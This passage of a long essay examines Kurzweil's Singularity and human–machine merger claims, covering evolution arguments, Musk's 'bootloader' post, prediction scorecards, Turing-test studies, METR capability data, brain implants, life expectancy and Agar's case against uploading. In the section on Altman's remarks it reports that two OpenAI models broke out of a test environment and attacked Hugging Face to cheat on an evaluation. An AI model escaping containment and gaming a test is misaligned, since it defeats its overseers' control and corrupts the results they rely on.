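Dawkins's kind of progress gives Kurzweil only limited support. It has no single destination, since a mole can become better adapted to its way of life by going nearly blind. It need not make any animal better off either. If cheetahs and gazelles both become faster, the cheetahs may go hungry and the gazelles may die as often as before.

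Kurzweil's argument depends most on a trend towards intelligence. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued for something close to this in *Life's Solution* (2003), claiming that evolution repeatedly produces the same solutions and that something like human intelligence was therefore likely to appear. Crows, dolphins and apes did evolve their intelligence separately. But only one lineage has built computers, and a single case can't show how likely that step was.

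### Choosing is different from evolving

Even a real trend in nature would not show what we should value. Parasitism has evolved independently more than two hundred times among animals. This pattern is far better attested than the rise of technology, but nobody concludes from it that people should become parasites.

In "The Misnomer of Transhumanism as Directed Evolution" (2011), the legal scholar Andrew Askland objected to the whole comparison between enhancement and evolution, arguing mainly that chosen enhancement works differently. Natural selection has no goal. Inherited differences arise regardless of whether they are useful, and some become more common because their bearers leave more descendants. People who enhance themselves start with a goal and look for a way to reach it. A woman who takes a drug to improve her memory changes within her own lifetime and does not pass the change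 to her children, if she has any.

Natural selection tested the human heart over many generations, as people lived or died with it. No brain implant has been tested that way, so calling one the next stage of evolution is no reason to trust it. Equally, critics can't condemn an implant for defying evolution, since vaccines and spectacles did not evolve either.

Kurzweil can partly answer that technological development resembles natural selection, since inventors try many designs, customers reject most of them, and engineers copy and vary the ones that sell. Animal breeders also chose traits deliberately, and Darwin still found their work a useful comparison. But these similarities concern how designs spread. A person deciding whether to merge with a machine has to ask what the machine is for and whether she wants it, and she can't learn this from which designs sold best.

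The rule that evolution increases order doesn't tell us what to value, because Kurzweil measures order by how well information fits a purpose. Suppose a couple can afford either neural implants or a third child. The child increases order more if the purpose is to leave descendants, while the implants do if the purpose is to process information. The couple can't use the rule to choose between them until they have decided what they want, and by then they no longer need it.

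If he says that evolution supplies the purpose, and that it is survival, he has a poor argument for becoming more complicated, because bacteria have already survived for more than three billion years. If he says instead that the purpose is greater intelligence, he is stating a value of his own. It may be a good one, but he would have to defend it without appealing to evolution.

### Enhancement without belief in progress

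A transhumanist need not believe in progress. Émile Torres argued this under the pen name Philippe Verdoux, before leaving the movement. In *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, Verdoux (2009) rejects the idea that history is a record of improvement and expects the future to be dangerous, but still concludes that people should pursue enhancement.

The first argument against progress is that technology has added new ways for humanity to end. Before 1945, one or two kinds of event, such as an asteroid impact, might have ended humanity. Bostrom's 2002 list has 23 categories, most of them products of technology, which is a 12- to 23-fold increase within a century. Verdoux imagines an "existential risk singularity", when new dangers appear so fast that they rupture history. But this count has the same weakness as Kurzweil's chart, because people have studied such risks closely only in recent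 decades. Four of the 23 categories are also catch-alls for "something unforeseen", so the hydrogen bomb is better evidence of growing risk than the length of the list.

A stronger argument is that histories of invention leave out how often new technologies solve problems that earlier ones created. Some early supporters of the petrol car recommended it as a way to reduce pollution, because it would clear horse manure from the streets. Kurzweil proposes microscopic police robots to stop other microscopic robots from consuming the environment. If the police robots worked perfectly, a historian who recorded only that solution would call it a great advance, even though people would be about as safe as they are now, when neither kind of robot exists.

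Verdoux also disputes the starting point of Kurzweil's comparisons. Kurzweil asks who would want to return to the short, poor and diseased lives of a couple of centuries ago. The anthropologist Mark Cohen, on whom Verdoux relies, thought that European city dwellers between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries may have been among the worst-nourished and shortest-lived people in history. He found that health generally declined after people took up farming, and that it improved mainly in the twentieth century and mainly for the affluent. Starting from London in 1700 makes the long-term trend look better than starting from hunter-gatherers would. This weakens the claim that technology has always improved life, though not the case for modern medicine, which has kept more children alive.

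Verdoux concludes that change counts as progress only if it moves towards a goal that people value, which in this case is survival. Verdoux argues that transhumanist technologies would raise the risk of extinction, but that trying to give them up would raise it more, because a ban would drive research underground, as Prohibition did with brewing. Cleverer people might also manage the dangers better. Verdoux calls this reluctant acceptance of the technologies "rational capitulationism".

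The comparison of risks is the doubtful part of this argument. An amateur working in secret may be more careless than a laboratory, but amateurs would be far fewer and have less money and worse equipment. Better memory and reasoning would also help a terrorist. Still, unlike Kurzweil's argument, this one has a stated goal and a reason why enhancement might serve it, and a reader can dispute either without first taking a view on the history of life.

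### Are machines our descendants?

Other writers appeal to evolution to decide how people should feel about their successors. In a 2023 essay that Ćirković quotes, Hanson says that future AIs of human ability will be "literally our descendants" rather than competing aliens. He argues that anyone who instinctively wants to fight them because they are strange is making "a huge evolutionary mistake", since natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, including very different ones.

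Hanson is right that strangeness alone is a poor reason for hostility to AI, since people's biological descendants in ten thousand years would probably seem strange too. But AIs are not "literally" descendants in the genetic sense. Natural selection made parents care for children because children carry copies of their genes, and an AI carries none. A man who gave everything to a machine and nothing to his daughter would be failing by the standard of passing on genes. Hanson could widen "descendant" to include anything that inherits human knowledge or culture, as AI systems do by learning from human writing. But then he can't rely on instincts that selection produced for genetic descendants.

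A choice can also be a mistake by the standard of natural selection without being one for the person who makes it, as with couples who are glad they used contraception. Like Moravec's talk of "mind children", Hanson's argument leaves open whether the machines will share human values.

Ćirković uses evolution more cautiously, to argue that a new kind of being need not destroy the old. Microbes that breathe oxygen did not wipe out those that live without it. Bacteria gained more places to live after complex cells evolved, including inside larger organisms, and birds and lizards flourished alongside mammals. He accuses both critics and many transhumanists of imagining evolution as a ladder on which each new arrival pushes the last one off. He adds that a world without beings shaped like us might still contain our values, and that the outcome depends on people's decisions.

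His examples show that replacement isn't inevitable, but they are less reassuring about whether it is likely. Several other kinds of human, including Neanderthals, were alive 100,000 years ago, and all of them are now extinct, probably in part because of us. The species most at risk are often those that need the same land, food or energy as a stronger newcomer. Species that survive may also lose a great deal. Microbes that can't tolerate oxygen persist in mud and in animals' guts, and chimpanzees in the forests that people have not cleared.

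Ćirković dismisses much of the fear of AI as a result of this ladder picture. Some of it may be, but Yudkowsky, whose work he cites as an example, worries that people will not be able to control machines with aims that differ from their own. That worry does not depend on seeing AI as a stage of evolution.

### Musk's "biological bootloader"

The dispute over successors reached a much larger audience on 5 October 2026, when Elon Musk posted on X that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and is then no longer needed.

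Musk had used the image before, at first to express a fear. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* reports that he wrote in August 2014, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader". Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* quotes his forecast from April 2025 that it "increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". The later post presents this outcome as a kind of success, which requires an argument about value that the post does not contain.

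Many readers took Musk's post to mean that machines should replace people. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects several such responses. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and said that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, a rival of Musk's AI business, understood him to say that people are building a successor species. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) offers a milder reading, that Musk had recast his old warning but was still concerned about the risks of AI.

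Musk gave his own account in an interview broadcast on 1 December. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese translation, reports his prediction that digital intelligence will exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more. He denies that people should therefore give way to it. He says that nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are, and that people should remain as a final safeguard. He most likes the future in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where superintelligent machines look after people and help them flourish. He also recalls that Larry Page, a founder of Google, once called him a "speciesist" for insisting that people must survive, and that he asked Page whose side Page was on.

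The interview counts against the strongest version of the replacement reading, but Musk gave it after two months of criticism, so it is weaker evidence of what he meant in October than a statement made before the criticism would be. In October he said that humanity can succeed by launching something else. He did not say that people should disappear, but he set no condition about what happens to humanity afterwards, so a reader could find his words alarming without misquoting him.

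Much of the argument's persuasive force comes from the bootloader metaphor. An engineer writes a bootloader to start another program, so it succeeds when that program starts. As far as anyone knows, no one made human beings for that purpose. If people do build a superintelligence, they will have come first, and it could not have existed without them. The same is true of a grandmother and her grandson, but few people would judge the success of her life by whether he was born.

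Comparisons with growing up can also mislead. In an open letter that Torres quotes, the writer Scott Alexander warned that banning smarter-than-human AI for good would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". We know what a child normally becomes because we have seen adults, but nobody has seen a grown-up civilisation. Calling ours a child therefore assumes that superintelligence is part of its healthy development, which supporters of a ban deny.

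## Which predictions have come true

Vinge and Kurzweil dated many of their forecasts, so readers can check those without agreeing on which outcomes would be good. In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029, links between brains and the cloud in the 2030s, and the Singularity in 2045. Some of these forecasts concern machines and others concern human bodies and brains, and a merger of humans and machines requires both kinds to come true at roughly the same time.

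| About | Forecast | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | A computer beats the world chess champion (Kurzweil) | By 1998 | Right, in 1997 |
| Machines | A supercomputer reaches 20 petaflops (Kurzweil) | 2009 | About three years late |
| Machines | A computer passes the Turing test (Kurzweil) | By 2029 | Right for easier versions of the test |
| Machines | Greater-than-human intelligence (Vinge) | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
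| People | Drugs that keep people slim (Kurzweil) | 2010 to 2015 | Partly right |
| People | Convincing virtual touch, widely available (Kurzweil) | 2019 | Wrong |
| People | Detailed understanding of every brain region (Kurzweil) | About 2025 | Wrong |
| People | Nanotechnology that can make almost any product (Kurzweil) | 2020s | Not so far |
| People | Brains linked to the cloud (Kurzweil) | 2030s | Not due, and far off |
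| Both | The Singularity (Kurzweil) | 2045 | Not due |

### Where 2045 comes from

Kurzweil based his best-known date on calculations about hardware. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs those calculations from his 2005 book.

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
2. The world will by then spend at least $10¹² a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000. Each year's new hardware will therefore perform at least 10²⁶ computations per second.
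3. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶, so each year's new computers will match the whole of humanity.
4. Kurzweil does not call this the Singularity, because he thinks it will not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations per second. Each year's new hardware will then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains today, which he considers profound enough.

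AI Impacts could not see why the threshold for the Singularity should be a billionfold increase, or why matching all of humanity in the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, so reaching it in 15 years requires one doubling every six months. At that pace, a millionfold threshold would bring the Singularity forward by about five years, and a trillionfold threshold would delay it by about five.

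The pace of doubling matters even more. Kurzweil expected doubling times to keep shrinking, but his latest figure is sixteen months. At that rate, thirty doublings would take forty years, which would move the Singularity from the mid-2040s to the early 2070s, even if the forecast for the early 2030s is right.

Kurzweil acknowledged in 2005 that hardware also needs software, which he expected to come from reverse-engineering the brain. He argued that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and that working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts pointed out that he never measured this progress in years, so he had no strong reason to think the software would be ready when the hardware was.

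Kurzweil's calculation gives a date by which computers should be extremely powerful. None of its steps involves people merging with machines, so he would have reached the same date even if he had expected nobody ever to have a brain implant.

### How Kurzweil marked his own work

Kurzweil has often cited his record as a reason to trust his predictions for later dates. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong, and so claimed a success rate of 86 per cent.

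For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the researcher Stuart Armstrong divided the same book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Most of them rated only some of the statements. A second group also rated the statements through Youtopia, a website that gave people points for good works. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 judgements.

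| Who marked the forecasts | Year forecast | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

(Kurzweil's row omits the 12 per cent he marked as partly correct, and the other rows omit "cannot decide".)

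Kurzweil's leniency about timing explains little of the gap. He counts a forecast as essentially correct if it comes true a year or two late, arguing that his critics expected delays of decades or centuries. Only 12 of the 147 forecasts depend on this leniency, and without them he would still claim that 78 per cent were correct.

Kurzweil read his forecasts loosely when he assessed them. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct, citing iPods that people pinned to their blouses and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on a person's desk, and he expected processors with several cores to make up the difference. Someone who expected computers to be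 built into the clothes themselves would mark both forecasts false.

The totals also depend on how the assessor divides up the text. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil had earlier found 108 predictions in the same book and marked 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94 per cent in all. One passage predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so the passage counted as half correct even though its only bold claim was wrong.

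The volunteers could be mistaken too. Some probably did not know about devices that were already on sale, and they often disagreed with one another. Armstrong told them to ignore how trivial a statement was, so easy forecasts counted as much as hard ones (*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, 2020). Still, their marks are better evidence than Kurzweil's, because they had no reputation at stake and were judging what an ordinary reader would take the words to mean.

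Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was far better than chance for such specific claims, and he called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. But nobody knows how many of them would have come true by chance. A fair comparison would need other people's forecasts from 1999 about the same things.

The five statements for 2019 that the volunteers unanimously rejected were all about virtual presence or touch, such as the claim that a fully convincing "tactile environment" would be widely available. A reader of Armstrong's first assessment said in 2020 that Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware and biology.

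### Machine intelligence

In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with Kurzweil betting that one would. Under their rules, each of three judges interviews the computer and three people for two hours apiece, and the computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human.

Computers have passed shorter versions of the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave judges five minutes to talk to a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, objected that Turing had set no time limit. They let 37 judges take as long as they liked, and GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, fooled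 only one.

Giving judges more time does not seem to be enough to expose a newer model. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran 36 games in Finnish (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). The games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes each. The researchers expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because it had presumably learned from far less Finnish than English. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges did worst when they treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author.

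The sample was only 36 games. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect identification, the judges scored 0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. They may therefore have had some ability to spot the machine that was not detected in so small a sample. None of these experiments followed the rules of Kurzweil's bet, but he now looks likely to win it.

A model that can pass for human in conversation can't necessarily do human work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the work a model can do by its "time horizon". This is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, or more than three working days.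 It had been about an hour in March 2025, and METR found that it was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software.

A tenfold increase in this measure does not always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Early progress through that range was therefore easier than it looked. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, so this problem does not account for the recent rise from one hour to 27 hours.

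Models do less well where success is hard to check. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's measure with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the forecast lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Everyday research is messier than a test with a checkable answer, so Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume that someone could hand over any 27-hour job to a model.

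METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives a wide range of uncertainty, from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

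Most forecasters have recently been too cautious about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly.

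Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has expected human-level AI in about 2028 since at least 2011. He has put the chance of "minimal AGI", roughly a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can, at about 50 per cent by 2028. Kurzweil's predicted date of 2029 seemed eccentric to many researchers in 1999, but some now think it is too late.

### Altman's announcement

"We are now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman said on a podcast in July 2026. A few days earlier, two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. The analyst Brian Jackson replies in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the models were still pursuing a task that people had set, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down.

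Riemer and Peter (2026), two researchers at the University of Sydney, go further. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, they argue that a singularity requires machines that repeatedly improve themselves and exceed human intelligence, and that today's AI does neither. A trained model cannot change its own parameters as it runs, so the model that attacked Hugging Face learned nothing from the attack. People have to start another training run to make a better one. Riemer and Peter also reject the idea that AI can "surpass" people, because human and machine abilities cannot be ranked on a single scale. For example, a model may draft a contract better than nearly all people can and still fail at something any child can do.

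The point about fixed parameters is true but does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Good's machine designs a better machine, which it can do without altering itself. If each generation of models speeds up research on the next, as METR found at Anthropic, improvements can compound even though no finished model changes. Riemer and Peter could reply that people still direct the process. That was a fair description in July 2026, but it gives no reason to think people will always have to.

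Intelligence is not one quantity, but this matters less than some critics suggest. A machine that was better than people at AI research, engineering and persuasion could transform the world even if it were very bad at folding laundry.

Whether Altman is right depends on how the Singularity is defined. Technology is changing extremely fast, which satisfies the loosest definitions. Vinge required greater-than-human intelligence, and nobody has shown that a machine has it in all areas. Kurzweil's version includes a merger between humans and machines, which has hardly begun. Riemer and Peter attribute to Vinge a definition that mentions only machines, although three of his four routes to the Singularity involved people. Neither Altman nor his critics ask whether human beings have become more intelligent.

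### Brains and bodies

In 2005 Kurzweil expected a detailed understanding of all regions of the human brain within two decades, a forecast that was wrong by a wide margin. In 2024 researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram is only a first step towards explaining what a brain does.

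He also predicted that nanotechnology would be able to make almost any physical product in the 2020s. Biologists can now design new proteins by computer, but with three years left in the decade, nobody has a machine that assembles shoes or laptops from cheap raw materials.

He did better with weight drugs. He expected that within five to ten years a drug would block a gene that makes fat cells store energy, so that people could eat freely and stay slim. American regulators approved liraglutide for weight loss in December 2014, just within that period, but its effect was modest. Semaglutide followed in 2021, and patients in its main trial lost about 15 per cent of their weight. He was roughly right that effective drugs would come, though he expected them somewhat too early. He was wrong about how they would work, since both drugs work largely by making people want to eat less.

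### Brain implants

Kurzweil's link to the cloud would need to carry thoughts in both directions between computers and the upper layers of the cortex. The best-known existing device, a brain implant made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink, is far simpler. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental and that just over 30 people have received it so far. In November 2026, Neuralink announced that American regulators had cleared the company to begin a pivotal trial, the kind of study companies use to seek approval for sale. People with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses them, may be able to join the trial.

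A surgical robot inserts flexible threads of electrodes into the brain. Software then translates the person's intended movement into a command, such as moving a cursor. In *The Merge*, Vance writes that the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, gained a "simple but awesome power". Bradford Smith, the first recipient with ALS, can type using brain signals alone. The implant does not cure paralysis or restore natural speech, and it does not improve memory or reasoning.

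Neuralink reported in 2024 that Arbaugh had controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second, close to the 10 or so that its engineers managed with a mouse. Arbaugh's rate is less than a tenth of what Vinge thought would greatly help paralysed people. Other research groups have decoded attempted speech at 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the pace of conversation. This is an enormous gain for someone who cannot speak, but it brings them towards ordinary human ability rather than beyond it.

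Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, or roughly one for every 16 million neurons in the cortex. The neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Even exponential growth at that pace would take ten more doublings, or seventy years, to reach a million electrodes, so Kurzweil could not rely on it to close the gap soon. Companies with more money may go faster, but they would have to go about five times as fast to match the sixteen-month doubling time Kurzweil gives for computing.

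The brain may also impose its own limit. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated that people act on information at only about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, speaking or solving a puzzle. If so, a faster connection between brain and computer would not by itself make anyone think faster. The estimate does not refute Kurzweil, who wants to add artificial cortex rather than speed up the existing cortex, but nobody has yet added artificial cortex to a person.

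A transhumanist could point to cochlear implants, which send signals into the nervous system and have restored some hearing to more than a million people. They show that the brain can learn to use an artificial input. But they took decades to develop, and their users generally hear less well than people with healthy ears.

### Life expectancy

Kurzweil expects people who look after themselves to reach "longevity escape velocity" around 2030, when medicine would add more than a year to their remaining life expectancy every year. *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (Olshansky et al., 2024) examined deaths between 1990 and 2019 in eight of the longest-lived countries, as well as Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy at birth rose by about six and a half years, or 0.22 years per year, and in most places the rise was slowing. Olshansky and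 colleagues concluded that unless medicine can slow ageing itself, no more than about 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100.

Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) reached a similar result with a different method in *Cohort Mortality Forecasts Indicate Signs of Deceleration in Life Expectancy Gains*, which followed people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. For people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy rose by about five and a half months with each birth year. For those born between 1939 and 2000, the forecast gain falls to two and a half to three and a half months. None of these generations is forecast to live to 100 on average.

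Much of the earlier gain in life expectancy came from preventing child deaths, which are now too rare for further reductions to add much. In Japan, women's life expectancy rose only from 86.8 years in 2014 to 87.1 in 2024, partly because Covid reversed some of the progress. These trends cannot rule out a future treatment for ageing, since nobody in the data had one. But they are strong evidence against the idea that ordinary medical progress is already carrying people towards escape velocity, four years before the predicted date.

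### If the machines arrive first

Even Kurzweil's own timetable leaves about nine years between human-level machines, which he expects in 2029, and links between brains and the cloud, which he expects in the late 2030s. At the doubling time he now gives, computing power per dollar would grow about a hundredfold in that gap. If the links took until 2050, it would grow about 55,000-fold.

If a teacher has her brain linked to the cloud in 2038, she will join machines that have been at least as capable as people for nine years, and her brain will supply a small part of the combined thinking from the first day. She may benefit greatly, as she does from a good hospital. But other people, or the machines, will already have made the most important decisions, including who can have a link and on what terms. Kurzweil promises that people will take part in the Singularity, but for her this would mean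 receiving its results rather than helping to shape it.

His best reply is that AI will speed up the brain research. It may well, since designing electrodes and interpreting neural signals are partly computing problems. But METR's evidence of acceleration comes from AI research, where an experiment can run overnight on a computer. An implant has to stay in a patient's head for years before doctors know whether it scars the tissue or stops working. And if superhuman machines did develop the link, people could merge only if whoever controlled the machines decided to build and share it, which falling computing prices would not guarantee.

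Another reply is that people are already taking part, because they use AI every day. This would fit Vinge's idea of intelligence amplification. An engineer who directs a team of AI agents can do more than she could alone. But if the agents need less direction each year, her contribution shrinks as the team improves. So far, the machines have improved much faster than the means of joining them to people, although Vinge expected amplification to be the easier route.

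Kurzweil treats progress in computing and medicine as one process because he thinks the law of accelerating returns applies to anything that becomes an information technology. In his 2010 review, he wrote that medicine had just made this transition, citing the falling cost of reading DNA. The cost of reading a human genome did fall, from nearly $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000 two decades later. Yet over much the same period, gains in life expectancy slowed in most of the longest-lived countries. Cheap data help researchers, but they improve patients' lives only after someone has found a treatment, tested it in human trials and persuaded people to take it.

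The way AI developed has separated the two processes further. In 2005 Kurzweil expected human-level software to come from a detailed understanding of the brain, which would also have given engineers much of the knowledge they needed to merge people with machines. Instead, companies trained large neural networks on human writing. The resulting systems can now do days of skilled work, while neuroscientists are still mapping the brains of flies and mice. Kurzweil may prove right about the date of human-level AI, but this route to it has not produced the understanding of the brain that he expected the merger to rely on.

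Superhuman machines could therefore arrive by 2030 while nearly everyone's brain stayed as it is. That would fulfil Vinge's forecast and come close to fulfilling Moravec's. One reason Kurzweil gives for welcoming the new era is that people alive now will have a place in it, but in this case they would not.

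## Would radical enhancement be good for people, and do they want it?

If a safe way of merging with machines arrived while people now alive could still use it, they would have to decide whether using it would be good for them. The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks most would be worse off. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he rejects radical enhancement but defends "moderate" enhancement, which raises an ability to a level within or close to what human beings can already reach. His markers for the human limit include Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at the age of 122. Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* (2021) gives running like a cheetah as an indisputable example of radical enhancement.

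### Agar's case for stopping early

Agar denies that more enhancement is always better. McBain (2014), in *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"*, explains why by distinguishing two kinds of good. External goods, such as prize money or a cure for cancer, are results that a person might also get in another way. Internal goods come only from exercising the ability itself, as when a pianist enjoys working out how a fugue fits together. In Agar's view, external goods keep increasing as an ability grows, but internal goods eventually decline. The best level for a person is the point after which gains in external goods no longer make up for the internal goods lost.

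Chess is one of his examples. Deep Blue stored 700,000 games and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. A player with a chip of that power in her head would win far more often, but she would miss Kasparov's experience of developing a talent over many years. A critical review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that people brilliant enough to find our problems boring would find harder ones. The later history of chess gives some support to both sides. Anyone with a phone can now get better moves than a grandmaster's, yet millions of people still play without help, so they evidently value playing at a human level. But they can do so because they can put the phone away, and a chip with an off switch would leave them equally free.

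Agar also thinks that people enjoy one another's achievements by imagining themselves achieving the same things. Someone who has kicked a ball about in a park has some idea of what Lionel Messi experiences, but not of what a robotically enhanced Messi would experience, so the enhanced player's goals would mean less to her.

The most important losses concern other people. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) writes that most parents would be chilled to learn that they will soon be unable to protect their children, and he suspects they would be equally chilled to learn that they will soon not care. Radical enhancement might leave a mother able to look after her son but remove her wish to do so. She might not regret this, because what Agar calls a "transformative change" alters the standards by which a person judges her life. He compares it to *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which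 people taken over by aliens are content and urge everyone else to join them. A person's gladness afterwards is therefore weak evidence that she chose well.

The same review points out that Romans who feared Christianity and white southerners who feared racial integration also saw a threat to their deepest values. Such a threat counts against a change only if the values are worth keeping. Love for one's children clearly is worth keeping, but Agar cannot assume the same of everything people now care about.

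In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, a reply to the blogger John Danaher, Agar (2014) says there is nothing objectively inferior about being a posthuman or a chimpanzee, but that it would be wrong for him to become either, given what he values. Blackford objects that people's values differ more than this argument allows, and that some people already chafe at human limits. Agar's argument therefore gives a strong reason against becoming posthuman to someone whose life centres on her family and the novels of Jane Austen, and a weaker one to someone who has always wanted to know what lies beyond human understanding.

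### The wager against uploading

Agar's separate argument against transferring a mind to a computer starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to the ones that come in. People outside think that someone in the room understands Chinese, but nobody does. Searle concludes that a computer, which also only follows rules for handling symbols, does not understand or think. If he is right, an uploaded mind would talk and act like the original person but have no experiences.

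Kurzweil thinks Searle is wrong, but he accepts that science alone cannot settle questions about consciousness. Agar presents the choice to upload as a bet and argues that this doubt is enough to make it irrational.

| | The upload is conscious and is you | The upload is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| You refuse | You live, with the enhancements a living brain allows | The same |
| You upload and destroy your brain | You live, with far greater enhancements | You are dead |

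Agar considers someone who is 80 per cent confident that Kurzweil is right, and argues that the remaining 20 per cent of doubt, or even less, should decide the matter against uploading. This does not follow from the percentages alone. If death counts as 0, the life of someone who refuses as 1, and the life of a successful upload as *u*, then uploading is worth 0.8*u* on average, which is more than 1 whenever *u* is greater than 1.25. If the chance of failure were only 1 per cent, the life of a successful upload would have to be only about 1 per cent better than the life of someone who refuses. So Agar needs to show that uploading would add little to what people could have without it.

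Agar compares two lottery tickets, one with a one-in-ten chance of $1 million and the other with a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. Each is worth $100,000 on average, but most people would prefer the first, because the first million satisfies most of their wishes. Similarly, people who can already stay healthy for centuries and learn languages easily would have few wishes left that only uploading could satisfy. He adds that an upload who had stopped caring about her family might be worse off by her present standards, in which case *u* would be less than 1.

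The wager against uploading is persuasive for someone with a long and healthy life ahead of her. Agar assumes that most candidates will be in this position, because he expects medicine to stop ageing before anyone can upload a mind. Current trends in life expectancy give little support to that assumption. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for a woman with a month to live, since she has almost nothing to lose.

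The chance of failure may also be higher than his example suggests. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed academic philosophers in 2020, about 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that someone whose brain was replaced by a digital emulation would die, while about 27 per cent thought the person would survive. Asking the uploads would not settle the question, since an unconscious copy would also insist that it was conscious.

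Kurzweil's merger is harder to argue against. Agar counts it as uploading once electronic circuits, rather than neurons, do most of a person's thinking, and on Kurzweil's figures that would happen within a few years. But someone who adds circuits and keeps her brain alive does not obviously risk death. If Searle is right, she may remain a conscious human being aided by an enormous unconscious computer.

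### Bostrom's small steps

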